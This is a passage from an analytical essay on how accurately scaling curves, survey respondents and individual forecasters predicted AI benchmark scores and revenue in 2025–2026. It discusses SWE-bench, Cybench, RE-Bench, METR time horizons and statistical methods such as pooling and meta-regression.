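| Standard curve | 10^22 | 10-fold | 12 too low |

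An accurate forecast over a thousandfold increase in compute is remarkable, especially since the standard curve hardly improved with a hundred times more compute. The median error across the model families and benchmarks tested was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without. The benchmarks included competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of expert questions.

The comparison favours hints in two ways. van Adrichem and colleagues concentrate on cases in which some models in a family score zero and others don't, which give a standard curve the least information. They also chose the curve's formula after examining how accuracy varied across whole families, including the large models they later predicted, although they fitted its parameters only to small models. Delphi has only one model at 10^23 FLOP, and nobody has yet reported a hinted forecast made before the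 large model existed.

### Models that did not exist yet

Pimpale and colleagues made that kind of forecast in February 2025. They first compared six methods of predicting benchmark scores from compute or release date, using 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Some methods predict the score directly with an S-curve, while others first predict a measure of general capability and then convert it to a score. That measure is either a combination of results from many benchmarks or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers.

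Each method was fitted to the models released earlier and used to predict how the best of those released later would score. The table gives the typical error in points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts from release date were more accurate than forecasts from compute whenever there was an intermediate step. Release date reflects both growing compute and improving methods. The ranking is uncertain because the test included few frontier models and some of its windows covered only two months.

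For the real forecast, they used release date and Elo ratings, which are public for nearly all frontier models. They predicted January 2026 scores on three tests of AI agents: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (tasks from cybersecurity competitions) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where a score of 1 matches human experts). For the first two tests, they made one forecast for models with simple supporting software and a higher one for models with the best available software.

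Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed about a year earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest SWE-bench score, which Anthropic reported as 80.9%.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% (simple software 54%) | 88% | 80.9% |
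| Cybench | 35% | 66% (simple software 55%) | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

With the best software, the curve was 6 points too high on SWE-bench and 16 too low on Cybench. The typical error across the two was 12 points, not much worse than the 9.5 in the earlier test, even though the forecast reached almost a year ahead. Assuming no change would have produced a far larger error. On RE-Bench, the curve predicted only about a quarter of the improvement. That comparison is imperfect because the final score covers five of the seven problems and the curve relied on results from simple set-ups.

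Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when models would reach certain scores, and gave 95% intervals for the dates.

- **RE-Bench, expert level:** They expected this around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro reached it by the end of 2025.
- **SWE-bench Verified, 90%:** They expected this around March 2026, with an interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The best score in Amin's data, which run to March 2026, is about 81%.
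- **Cybench, 90%:** They expected this around December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got there earlier in 2026. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that it solved all 35 of the tasks tested, out of 40, at the first attempt.

An interval of almost eight years is hard to miss, so the RE-Bench result says little about whether the method's intervals are well calibrated.

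### Human forecasters

The curve was slightly more accurate than the survey median on the two benchmarks that the table compares directly. On RE-Bench, the survey respondents were almost exactly right, and the curve was less accurate. The respondents predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecast for OSWorld, which tests computer use, was 13 points too low.

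These respondents were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Other groups forecast less accurately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several kinds of forecaster on AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic.

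Todd's own forecasts from August 2025 were higher than most. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but they had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models scored 53% a year before that. For three of five formal forecasts, the results were within Todd's intervals or on course to be, and for the other two they were much higher. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so this is not a systematic sample, but the forecasts that missed were consistently too low.

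People did no better at predicting AI companies' revenue. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, came closer for the leading company. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario, although the company's valuation and the speed-up of AI research lagged behind the scenario.

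Simple trend lines, like human forecasters, underestimated progress. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of task that models can complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. Over two years, the old trend predicts about a ninefold increase, compared with about a hundredfold at the new rate.

### Which errors could pooling fix?

Some of these errors came from neglecting existing evidence. Todd, for example, admits treating a rise from 10% to 12% as the natural next step after a rise from 2% to 4%, when a rise from 10% to 20% is closer to the same improvement. Fitting any S-curve corrects for this automatically.

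Pooling would also help account for differences between developers. Anthropic's models average 6.9 points below Amin's line. A random intercept estimated from a few earlier Anthropic models would have removed some of the 12.4-point error, but not all of it, because individual releases ranged from 13 points below the line to 3 above.

The SWE-bench forecast may have been too high because the curve assumed that scores can reach 100%. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the questions are flawed, and found that all the models it had tested together solved only 87% of the questions. Scaling the S-curve down proportionally to a 90% ceiling would lower the forecast from 87% to 78%, close to the actual result. Epoch AI doubts that flawed questions fully explain why scores stopped near 80%. Still, a pooled model could use older benchmarks to estimate where scores usually level off.

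The misses on Cybench and RE-Bench look more like the result of a change in how models were trained. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curve almost entirely to models that predate reasoning models, and warned that it might therefore be too low. The survey respondents had seen early results from OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which may be why their RE-Bench forecast was so much more accurate. But their Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, partly because many thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Better supporting software also raised scores, so it is impossible to say how much of either miss came from the new kind of training.

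More data from before a change of regime makes a forecast worse by increasing confidence in it without reducing its error. With results from twice as many models, a forecaster in 2023 would have predicted the same ninefold increase with more confidence.

The pattern of errors can help to distinguish random differences between model families from a change of regime. Random differences will put some new models above the forecast and others below, while after a change of regime most will miss on the same side. With a 98% boundary, about two of the next 100 models should exceed it. If the models are independent, eight or more will exceed it by chance only about one time in a thousand. Fine-tuned versions of one base model aren't independent, so an analyst should count base models. This check can show that a curve is out of date, but only after the new models have appeared.

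A forecaster who suspects a change in trend can hedge, as Todd's early forecasts often did by falling halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. On a logarithmic scale, halfway between the old trend's ninefold increase and the actual hundredfold increase is thirtyfold, which would have been too low by a factor of about three instead of eleven. The next change may be a slowdown, which *METR Time Horizons* predicts for 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute.

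A meta-regression can formalize this hedge with a random effect for era, which has its own standard deviation, τ. But these benchmark series contain only one clear speed-up, and the two eras it separates are too few to estimate τ. The analyst would have to choose a prior for τ, and that prior would largely determine how wide the forecast is.
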